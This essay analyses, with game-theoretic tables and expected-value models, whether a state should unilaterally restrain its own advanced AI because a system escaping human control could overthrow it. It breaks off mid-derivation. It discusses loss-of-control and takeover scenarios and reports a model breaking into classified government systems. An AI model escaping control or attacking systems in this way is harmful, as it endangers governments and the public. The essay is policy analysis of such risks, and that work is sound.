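# Unilateral caution when a state's own AI is the main loss-of-control danger

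## The claim and the games used to test it

Unilateral caution means that a state holds back its own most advanced AI systems whether or not a rival does the same. Its defenders argue that this is in the state's own interest. If a company inside the country builds an AI that nobody can control, the government stands to lose its power to that AI, and a rival's promise to hold back would not prevent this. Opponents fear that a state that stops while its rival carries on may end up facing a weapon it cannot match. The dispute matters for diplomacy because a state that has its own reasons to stop does not need a treaty to make it do so.

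Suppose officials learn that their country's strongest AI system may slip out of human control while a rival country keeps building its own. They can order the developer to halt and watch the rival catch up, or let the work continue and accept the danger at home. Washington came fairly close to this position in 2026. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), by Andrea Miotti, head of the non-profit ControlAI, recounts that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because of its skill at cyberattacks, and that the head of the National Security Agency confirmed the model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The Trump administration set up voluntary reviews before release. It later used export controls to keep foreign nationals away from the technology, and Anthropic had to disable both Mythos and a scaled-back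 version. None of these steps depended on an agreement with China, but they addressed the danger from hackers and foreign users, not the separate problem of a system that escapes everyone's control.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. This requires capabilities strong enough to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment setting that gives the system access and opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that the capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

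Own-source risk is the part of a state's loss-of-control risk that comes from systems built under its own jurisdiction. Restraint means pausing or slowing the development or deployment of those systems, or making it safer, so people who all favour "restraint" can want quite different things.

### The selfish case for caution, and the reply

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, made the case in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024). He criticizes the "entente" strategy, under which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep chips from its adversaries and bargain from a position of strength. Tegmark argues that the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most tasks) is a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes, rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than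 the loser. He thinks this because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

From this Tegmark derives a sequence. The United States and China each adopt safety standards purely out of national self-interest, and each stops its own companies from deploying AI that they cannot control. The two have reason to coordinate only after that, first by harmonising their standards and then by jointly pressing other countries to follow. Controllable "tool AI" proceeds at full speed, while AGI waits until its makers can give quantitative safety guarantees, much as a new drug waits for approval. The standards would cover the development as well as the deployment of potentially uncontrollable AGI. A month later he told the Euronews reporter Pascale Davies, for *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race* (2024), that Americans would set such standards "not to appease China,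 but simply for their own purposes".

He offers drugs and aircraft as a precedent, since countries wrote safety rules for their own benefit and their regulators compared notes afterwards. This is a good precedent for the idea that a state will protect itself without a treaty, but a weaker one for a contest between great powers, because no country feared being conquered if it tested drugs too slowly. Some in Washington did have conquest in mind when they considered AI. In November 2024, a commission that reports to Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, and Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, answered that this would be a suicide race too.

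By 2025 Tegmark was distinguishing between two races. In a debate that The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* carries in full, he accepted a race for economic and military dominance, which a country wins with powerful tools it can control. He rejected a race to be first to release superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly every field, before anyone can control it. He put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if governments keep regulating as little as they do now. His opponent, the policy writer Dean Ball, put the chance of AI systems seizing the world and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01 percent. With estimates that far apart, they could disagree about policy even if they agreed about strategy.

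Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, defends something more modest. Writing in Time in 2023, she pointed out that a party to a classic arms race could always, in theory, get ahead and win. With AI the winner may be the AI itself, and then rushing can be the losing move even for someone who cares only about their own side. Whether it is depends on several facts:

- how much safety a slower pace buys
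- how far one party's safety work protects everybody
- whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster
- how much the danger grows when more parties speed up
- how the others respond

She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob.

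Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts the common reply that companies and countries are plainly racing, but argues that this doesn't show that their incentives are those of a race. In the paper's analogy, several cities each rush to haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can do the same, and nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The neighbours' hauling gives a city no reason to want the biggest horse in its own square. The distinction matters in practice because people use "we have to win the race" to justify imposing large risks on others and not talking to the other side. Both justifications require the incentives to be those of a race, which can't be inferred just from people moving fast.

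Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the incentives are exactly those of a race. In *the free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares a lead of one to three years with the American-led coalition's edge over Iraq in the Gulf War, where the ground fighting took 100 hours. He thinks a country with such a lead could defeat even a nuclear deterrent by finding hidden submarines and sending swarms of tiny drones against the launchers. If AI systems start to improve AI very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough, so that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He sees the Chinese Communist Party as the rival, and argues that it could use the technology to make its rule permanent. He considers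 a safety treaty fanciful because the temptation to break out of it would be too great.

Aschenbrenner expects that keeping control of superhuman systems will be hard, and that the leader may need to delay by six months at a critical moment or turn much of its computing power over to safety research. In his view, a two-year lead would give the United States room for that delay, but a two-month lead would leave no margin at all. Unlike Tegmark, he makes restraint depend on how far behind the rival is.

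### The argument in five premises

Written out, the argument for holding back alone needs all of the following.

1. Much of the danger of losing control comes from the state's own systems.
2. The state itself bears enough of the loss for that danger to count in a selfish calculation.
3. What the state would gain by going ahead is not worth the risk.
4. The rival's conduct does not reverse the verdict.
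5. The state can see all this, and it can control its developers.

Premise 2 is needed because a catastrophe can be enormous and still have little effect on the decision-maker's choice. Economists call harm that falls on others an externality, and a selfish decision-maker ignores it. Governments are more exposed to the harm than companies, because a state overthrown by an AI loses everything it had. Grace observed in Time that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to researchers and investors who chase fame and fortune. A government that relies on its developers to define the national interest could end up acting on their payoffs instead of its own.

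Ball objects to premise 3 because going ahead looks worthwhile if the risk is one in ten thousand. Aschenbrenner objects mainly to premise 4. So does the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, which describes conditions under which states race despite a high chance of catastrophe because they regard certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. This is the most awkward objection for defenders of caution because it holds even if nearly everything they say about the danger is true.

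Premises 1 to 4 concern what a well-informed state ought to do for its own good. Without premise 5, we cannot use them to predict what any state will do. Miotti believes that no country has an interest in building superintelligence, but also says that most policymakers do not yet take the danger seriously.

### Four games

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, makes premise 4 precise. In the simplest game, each of two states either restrains itself or races, building at full speed and accepting more risk. A *best response is* the choice that serves a player best given what the other does. A choice is *dominant* if it is best whatever the other player does. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither player would gain by changing only its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that this analysis identifies only which outcomes are stable given the players'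 preferences, and does not predict what the rival will do.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses three small games to show how much the outcome depends on the payoffs. In its arms race game, building weapons lowers a player's payoff by one, and a player who ends up with more weapons than the other takes everything the other has, worth ten. In each cell below, the state's own payoff comes first and the rival's second.

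**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **State races** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Racing is the dominant strategy because it gives a state 9 rather than 0 if its rival holds back, and −1 rather than −10 if its rival races. So both race and end up with −1, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by both holding back. The game is called the prisoner's dilemma after a story about two suspects who each do better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Both inform, and both get longer sentences than if they had stayed silent.

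This is a common model of AI competition. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, routinely pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the result from a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus the rival's capability times a weight, ψ. Pausing lowers a country's own capability and leaves the rival's unchanged, so in this formula it always makes the country less secure. But a runaway system does not reduce the country's security in the formula, because the paper treats strategic defeat as immediate and misalignment as a later danger. The whole case for unilateral caution rests on the harm a state would suffer from its own runaway system, and the formula cannot count as evidence against that premise because it leaves the harm out.

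Grace's second game includes the full loss. If anyone builds, everyone loses ten units, and whoever built also loses the one unit it took to build.

**Harmony game**

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 0, 0 | −10, −11 |
| **State races** | −11, −10 | −11, −11 |

Restraint is now the dominant strategy for both states. Neither has anything to gain by building, so neither has to trust the other. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) calls this kind of situation harmony and distinguishes it from cooperation, in which governments adjust their policies to one another because those policies would otherwise clash. "Where harmony reigns, cooperation is unnecessary," he writes. Grace's example is that people around the world eat almost no sand. They need no agreement to avoid it because they understand what eating it would do for them. She argues that if AI is dangerous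 enough to be a bad bet for each builder, spreading good information could achieve much of what people expect from a treaty.

Keohane also warns that harmony is rare in world politics, so a claim to have found it between Washington and Beijing deserves some suspicion. Grace can point to human cloning and human genetic modification, which countries barely pursue even though they have no explicit agreement about it and some might gain a competitive edge. But neither technology offered the prospect of a decisive military victory.

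Her third game sits between the other two. If anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that everything is destroyed. If the world survives, the arms-race rules apply, and a lone builder takes the other's ten units.

**Assurance game**

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **State races** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Neither choice is dominant in this game, because the state does better by matching its rival. Restraint is better if the rival restrains (0 against −1), and racing is better if the rival races (−6 against −10). The second case illustrates the Lowy Institute's point that a state would race despite a 50% chance of ruin. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. The game is also called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring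 down a stag only together but are each tempted to chase a passing rabbit.

The last game needs different payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race of many rounds. The payoffs for a single round are below, with safe play as restraint and unsafe play as racing.

**Deadlock**

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
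| **State races** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

In a deadlock, racing is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both players also prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so they have nothing to negotiate about. The security formula with the weight ψ also produces a deadlock whenever ψ is below 1, meaning that a country values its own capability more than it minds the rival's.

A deadlock may stop being one once the players count the danger to themselves. Over the whole race in that experiment, two players who always play safe collect 59 points each. Two players who never play safe each have an expected score of 68 points multiplied by the chance that their accumulated risk does not wipe them out. Once the chance of a wipe-out passes about 13 percent, the safe pair does better on average, which gives the players a common interest in playing safe that they had seemed to lack.

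Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, passes on the advice that an analyst who sees conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realise a common interest. An analyst who sees cooperation should likewise suspect harmony before admiring how the parties overcame temptation. The advice applies to AI because two states that build at full speed may be in a deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma, the worse equilibrium of an assurance game, or a harmony game that one or both have misread. Grace suspects the last of these in the case of the cities and their horses.

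### "If you do" and "whatever you do"

Grace's three games are the same game with different values of *x*, the chance that everything is destroyed once anyone builds. A state that builds alone has an expected payoff of 9 − 20*x*, against 0 for holding back, so it builds only if *x* is below 45 percent. If the rival is already building, the state expects −1 − 10*x* from joining in, against −10 for standing aside, so it joins in as long as *x* is below 90 percent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below 45 percent, an assurance game between 45 and 90, and a harmony game above 90. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, so the thresholds should not be read as estimates. With different numbers there would still be two thresholds, and a wide band could lie between them.

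In that band, a state holds back only if its rival does, while above it the state holds back whatever its rival does. Both sound like self-interested caution, and writers easily confuse them, but they require very different things of diplomacy. A state whose restraint is conditional needs to know what its rival is doing. An agreement can provide that information, and since neither side wants to race alone, it mostly has to give each side confidence that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would also have to provide inspection and penalties, because each side would gain by cheating. An agreement is redundant as a reason for restraint only when the state would hold back whatever its rival did.

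Tegmark's sequence of national rules first and coordination afterwards requires the unconditional kind. Other advocates of caution claim less. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites two works, one by Katzke and Futerman and one by Young, that call the race a trust dilemma, which is the conditional kind.

The unconditional claim also has a problem within Grace's own game. Once the rival builds, the chance of destruction is *x* whether or not the state joins in. Joining lowers the state's payoff by one unit but spares it a loss of ten if the world survives, so the state does better by joining whenever 10(1 − *x*) is more than 1, however large the catastrophe. Suppose that *L*, the state's own loss in a catastrophe, is 100 units instead of 10. The state becomes far more cautious about building first, refusing at any risk above about 8 percent, but it will still follow a building rival at risks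 up to 90 percent. A greater loss can deter a state from following a rival only if the state's own system adds to the danger from the rival's system, which the rules of Grace's game don't allow.

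## What a state gains and loses from its own system

Suppose for now that the state has no rival, so nobody overtakes it if it stops. Whether going ahead is worth the risk (premise 3) then depends only on the state's own system. Let *p* be the chance that this system escapes control. If it works, the state gains *V*, which covers everything from new medicines to tax revenue. If it escapes, the state loses *L*. If the state never builds the system, its payoff is zero.

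Going ahead has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*, so it pays when (1 − *p*)*V* exceeds *pL*. That holds as long as

*p* < *V* / (*V* + *L*).

Once *p* passes this threshold, a selfish state stops of its own accord. If *V* is 1 and *L* is 9, the threshold is 10 percent. At a risk of 8 percent, going ahead is worth 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20, and at 12 percent it is worth 0.88 − 1.08 = −0.20. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *V*. It is 1 percent for a state that thinks losing control would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, and 50 percent for one that thinks the two are equally large.

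### The loss to everyone else

A system that escapes in one country could do damage in every country. Someone who counted the whole world's losses would want the state to stop at a risk of *V*/(*V* + *L* + *E*), where *E* is the loss to other countries. That is 5.3 percent if *E* is also 9.

Below 5.3 percent, the state and the world both gain from going ahead, and above 10 percent both lose. In between, the state goes ahead although the world loses. At 8 percent, for example, the state expects to gain 0.20, while the world as a whole expects to lose 0.52. The externality by itself gives other countries a reason to pressure the state or offer it an agreement only in this band. Above 10 percent, the state already wants to hold back.

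The band may be much wider than in this example. If a catastrophe kills everyone and each death counts equally, the United States, with roughly one in 25 of the world's people, bears about 4 percent of the loss. *E* is then 24 times *L*, or 216, and the world's threshold drops to about 0.4 percent while the state's own stays at 10 percent. So a state acting only in its own interest can refuse a 15 percent risk and still accept a 5 percent risk, which is far above the world's threshold.

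Benefits also spill over, which raises the world's threshold. Other countries would get the new medicines too, if perhaps later and at a price. If they gain *B* when the system works, the world's threshold becomes (*V* + *B*)/(*V* + *B* + *L* + *E*). In the first example, with *E* at 9, a *B* of 1 brings it back up to 10 percent, the same as the state's own threshold. The two match whenever benefits spread abroad in the same proportion as losses. With a *B* of 3, the world's threshold rises to 18 percent, and the state is then more cautious than is best for the world. Military power is different because one country's gain from it may be a loss for others, which widens the gap between the two thresholds again.

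Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, made the corresponding argument about companies. They expect a company to spend too little on protecting and benefiting people who aren't its customers, because neither affects its revenue enough. Many of those people live in the company's own country, so their losses are part of *L* for its government even though they are an externality for the company.

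### How much risk the benefits could justify

The threshold is of little use without some idea of how *V* compares with *L*. The Stanford economist Charles Jones addressed this question in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in American Economic Review: Insights in 2024. He imagines a single planner who decides for everyone and has no competitor. Adopting AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, but it might kill everyone at the moment of adoption. Jones's cutoff for that risk is one minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it. This is the same threshold as above, with *V* as the improvement in people's lives and *L* as the lives they would have had anyway.

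The answer depends heavily on relative risk aversion, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, so satisfaction can grow without limit. Above 1, satisfaction has a ceiling. The table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction that the planner should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
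|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, the planner is quite conservative. Even infinite consumption hardly helps, because people who are already comfortable are fairly close to the ceiling on utility. They also have a lot to lose. Jones values a year of life in the United States at around $250,000, about six times what the average person consumes in a year. The exception is the last column, where halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Jones describes them as being in the same units as the risk, since both are about the chance of being alive.

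In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the distant future is more careful only if AI makes people richer without making them live longer. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If the death rate also halves, the same change raises the cutoff from about 30 to 91 percent, because future people would live longer too.

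Jones also has a simpler model, in which the danger builds up for as long as people use the AI. If each year of use carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, the best plan at γ = 1 is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. At γ = 2, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the best plan is to shut the AI down immediately at either value of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures. Nobody can currently tell a 1 percent yearly risk from a 2 percent one, so a government that took the model seriously and had roughly logarithmic preferences (γ near 1) would not know whether to run its AI for decades or not at all.

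The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a far larger *V*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares launching superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to playing Russian roulette. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400, so *V* is 1,360 years and *L* is 40. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97.1 percent. If the gain were only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33.3 percent.

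At these values, even a very pessimistic view of the danger doesn't settle the matter. Tegmark's estimate of a 90 percent chance of losing control is far above most of the cutoffs in Jones's table, but below Bostrom's cutoff of 97 percent. Ball's estimate of 0.01 percent is below all of them.

It is easy to read too much into Bostrom's 97 percent. It comes from a calculation in which a coin toss between doubling your remaining life and dying immediately is a fair bet, and he grants that few people would take that bet. The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and his later models allow for risk aversion and for waiting. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is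 58, is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom is weighing, and he worries about being killed by AI before he turns 65.

Leaving out the unborn is a serious gap in an account of what ought to happen, but it matters less when predicting what a selfish state would do, because governments answer to living people, and mostly to their own citizens. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick should want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do, and heads of government tend to be much older than the people they govern. So a state with no rival might still go ahead at risks that look reckless from outside, because it hopes for cures and long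 lives and counts only its own losses.

### Waiting for a lower risk

Now or never is seldom the real choice. A state can also build later, after more safety work. Suppose that waiting lowers the risk from *p* to *p′* and costs the state *d* in delayed benefits and other harm. Going ahead later is worth (1 − *p′*)*V* − *p′L* − *d*, and subtracting the value of going now shows that waiting is better when

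(*p* − *p′*)(*V* + *L*) > *d*.

With *V* = 1 and *L* = 9 as before, cutting the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent is worth 1, so waiting beats building now if the state loses less than 1 by delaying. This comparison assumes that the state will build the system eventually. A state that can also give up the project should want the risk to fall below 10 percent before it builds, because at 10 percent the system is worth nothing to it. At 5 percent the system would be worth 0.5, and waiting would beat both building now and giving up if the state lost less than 0.5 by delaying.

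Waiting can also make sense for a state whose risk is below its threshold. At a risk of 8 percent, the state would build if it had to choose now or never. But if a year of safety work would halve the risk to 4 percent, that year is worth 40 percent of everything the state hopes to gain. This is probably the more useful of the two arguments for caution, because an official can accept it without believing that the technology is a bad bet.

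The case for restraint fails completely if *p′* equals *p*, because a state that pauses without anyone learning anything loses *d* and is no safer. There is some reason to think that time helps. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites an argument by Geist and Lohn that a new military use of AI, such as tracking targets, is most dangerous just after it arrives and becomes less so as people gain experience with it. But people gain that experience partly through accidents, and there may be no chance to learn from losing control of a superintelligence.

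The externality makes a state too impatient as well as too bold. With *E* included, the same cut from 20 to 10 percent is worth 1.9 to the world, so if the loss from delay is 1.5, the state would press on even though waiting would be better for the world.

In Bostrom's timing model, the best length of time to wait depends heavily on how fast safety work reduces the risk. In the table below, the rows give the proportion by which the risk falls each year, and the columns give the initial risk. Each entry is the wait that maximises the expected remaining lifespan of people alive today, without discounting later years.

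| Yearly fall in risk | 5% at start | 20% at start | 50% at start | 95% at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

In the last column, launching has a 95 percent chance of killing everyone. If that risk will never fall, the people in this model should still launch at once, because they are going to die anyway and launching gives them a one-in-twenty chance of a very long life. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, they should wait more than fifteen years. A state that expects gains this large almost never faces a risk high enough to rule out launching for good, so its reason to wait is the hope of a lower risk later.

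Jones also notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further, and that his cutoffs apply from then on. Tom Houlden added pauses to Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024). An error in the original code affected the results on pausing. In the version Houlden corrected in August 2025, pausing is the better choice for some parameter values.

### The price of a year

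In Bostrom's model, a year of delay is worthwhile, roughly, if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more percentage points than the percentage of people who would die of other causes that year. Bostrom puts that death rate at 2.5 percent, based on an average of 40 years left to live. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this is much too high. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he uses the actual annual death rate of about 0.75 percent, or 60 million people out of 8 billion.

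The assumed death rate matters more than almost anything else in the model. For a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth a year, lowering only the death rate from 2.5 to 0.75 percent lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. The right rate is probably somewhere in between. Carlsmith's lower figure fits the first few years of a delay better, but people alive today will be older in a decade and will die at a higher rate.

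Carlsmith identifies a second downside of delay, which affects civilisation instead of individuals. Engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers unrelated to AI might have about a 0.1 percent chance each year of ending humanity's prospects, and a safe superintelligence might remove these dangers. Weighing both downsides, Carlsmith concludes that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this is easy to achieve for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades. He also doubts that Bostrom has described what living people want, since almost nobody arranges their life around surviving until superintelligence arrives.

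Carlsmith uses the same reasoning to criticise some of his allies, advocates of restraint who sometimes talk as if it were worth having even when the risk is 1 percent or less, or as if nobody should proceed without something close to a formal proof of safety. With *V* = 1 and *L* = 9, removing a 1 percent risk is worth only 0.1, so a state should not give up more than a tenth of the prize for it. A state should give up more if it thinks the loss would be far greater or if it counts *E*.

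### What to do with the time

The obvious use for the time gained by waiting is alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do most of it, because human researchers are few and slow. The state's rules therefore have to leave researchers enough computing power and access to fairly capable AI, which is itself a source of danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that today's humans aren't clever enough to solve the problem, would use the time to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade. Copying human brains into computers would also need a big research push, and fewer than 500 people now work directly on it. Neither plan is much use to a state that can wait only a few years.

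Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system instead of guessing about it. If that is right, a state should move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years before deploying the system widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But this works only if the finished system stays under control while researchers study it, and a system capable enough to justify the pause might escape from the laboratory. A state worried about escape therefore has to pause earlier.

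Carlsmith's idea of restraint also covers development. He pictures a safety standard to meet before each new stage, rather than one long pause after which the race resumes. He is fairly optimistic that a government could run such a system at home. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve or block new systems without owning them. This partly answers his main worry about restraint, that it would put too much power in too few hands. He thinks that worry applies mostly to international schemes that merge all AI development into one project or rely on one country's military dominance. His fear that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states applies only once there is a rival.

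Several of the other objections apply even to a state alone in the world. Better chips and algorithms may accumulate during a pause (an "overhang") and cause a dangerous jump in progress afterwards, which would make *p′* higher than it looked. Weaker AI systems already in circulation may make biological attacks easier in the meantime, which adds to *d* and is also, as Carlsmith notes, a reason to start any pause earlier. Bostrom worries that a pause that comes too soon will seem pointless and leave people less willing to pause again when it would help. He also warns that exemptions for national security would move the work from companies to the armed forces, where outsiders see less of it and destructive uses get more attention. A government that stops its own companies for its own safety will be strongly tempted to grant itself such an exemption, and it would then keep much of the risk it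 meant to avoid.

Even when a state has rivals, the case for waiting depends on whether waiting lowers the risk. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the other one does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the other country rushes, you have good reason to rush too. If it goes slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and the better world order you might get by winning may well not be worth that. This is an assurance game instead of a prisoner's dilemma, but only because going slowly lowers the risk. If the risk stayed at 50 percent however long the two countries took, neither would be any safer for going slowly when the other did.

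## Whose system causes the catastrophe

A state with a rival is in danger from the rival's AI, which it cannot switch off, as well as from its own. Halting its own work removes only the second danger. Premise 1, that much of the danger comes from the state's own systems, therefore depends on how much danger a second system would add once the rival's exists. Published models give very different answers, mostly because of assumptions stated in only a line or two. Restraint here means not building superintelligence at all, except where a model uses a milder sense.

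### When only the first system matters

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, describes two states that can each build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that builds alone always wins the race, and two builders are equally likely to win. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets *V* and the loser gets −*V*. If the winner loses control, both get −*L*.

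| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 0 | −(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* |
| **State races** | (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* | −*pL* |

*V* is missing from the bottom right cell because the state is as likely to win as to lose.

If the rival shows restraint, the state has the same threshold as a state without a rival, *V*/(*V* + *L*), or 10 percent if *L* is nine times *V*. Above this threshold, mutual restraint is stable, and the game is an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

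If the rival races, the state gains (1 − *p*)*V* by racing too, which is positive unless *p* is exactly 1. *L* does not appear in this expression because, as in Grace's game, standing aside does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. Even at a 99 percent risk, the state gains a little by racing. The game becomes a harmony game only when catastrophe is certain, a case the author dismisses as irrelevant to the real world.

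The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't work for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". A country can build nuclear weapons and leave them unused, but Ash thinks building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that held back has no way to respond if the other side builds in secret and keeps control. According to the post, the 50 percent figure is right only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. That is a fair reply on whether mutual restraint would be stable, but Ash is worried about a rival that has already cheated. Against such a rival, the post's model supports Ash more strongly than the 50 percent figure does, because no risk short of certainty makes holding back the better response.

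All this depends on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent it from being built. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes a similar assumption, which it calls "first-arrival closure".

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the same result with a model from finance. The first state to deploy pays *I*. If its system works, it gains *V* and the other state gets nothing. If the system escapes, which happens with probability *p*, both states lose *L*. Deploying first is better than coming second whenever (1 − *p*)*V* exceeds *I*. The expected loss from catastrophe, *pL*, is the same whichever state deploys first, so it drops out of the comparison. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

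Suppose that *p* is 20 percent and *I* is 1. Each state then wants to be first if *V* is above 1.25, whether *L* is 20 or 2,000. But deploying is worth more than nothing only if (1 − *p*)*V* also covers the expected loss from a catastrophe, which requires *V* to be above 6.25 when *L* is 20 and above about 501 when *L* is 2,000. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and this higher threshold the "suicide region", because each state deploys there although it expects to lose by doing so. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that waits can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

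Tan compares deploying first with watching the other side deploy. Tan doesn't consider the possibility that nobody deploys, because the paper assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will continue by default. The cancellation effect is therefore no argument against mutual restraint, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants a state to hold back regardless of what its rival does.

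### When one side's system is more dangerous

The cancellation is complete only if both systems are equally likely to escape. In Tan's model, a state that thinks its own system is safer has an extra reason to be first, a "saviour premium" equal to *L* times the difference in risk. If *L* is 9*V* and the state puts its own risk at 10 percent and the rival's at 30 percent, the premium is 1.8*V*, which is more than the prize itself. Because the premium grows with *L*, people who most fear a catastrophe may also be the most eager to race.

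Tan cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as leaders who justify going faster by saying that others would be less safe. They can't all be right about each other. Two states that both reason this way will race harder than either would if it thought the systems equally dangerous, and at least one of them will be doing so because it wrongly believes its own system is safer.

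The same arithmetic can favour restraint. Let *p*₁ be the risk from the state's own system and *p*₂ the risk from the rival's. If the LessWrong model has separate risks, holding back against a racing rival is better when

(*p*₁ − *p*₂)*L* > (2 − *p*₁ − *p*₂)*V*.

With *L* at 9*V*, a state whose own risk is 40 percent should stand aside for a rival whose risk is 20 percent, since 1.8 is more than 1.4. If its own risk is 30 percent, it should not stand aside, since 0.9 is less than 1.5. A lagging state might be in the 40 percent case if it could catch up only by skipping safety work. But to stand aside, it would have to admit that its adversary is building the safer system and accept whatever that adversary does with it.

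### When a late system can escape too

In the comments on the LessWrong post, its author considers the case where a misaligned system can cause catastrophe even if it arrives second. Harmony would then hold at every risk level above a threshold, which would depend on how likely the loser's system was to cause the catastrophe. The post does not derive this threshold, but doing so takes only a few lines of algebra.

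Let *r* be the chance that a system which arrives second and escapes still causes a catastrophe. In the post's main model, *r* = 0. Suppose the rival races.

If the state restrains, only the rival's system can harm it. The state gets −*L* if that system escapes and −*V* if it works, so its expected payoff is −(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*, as before.

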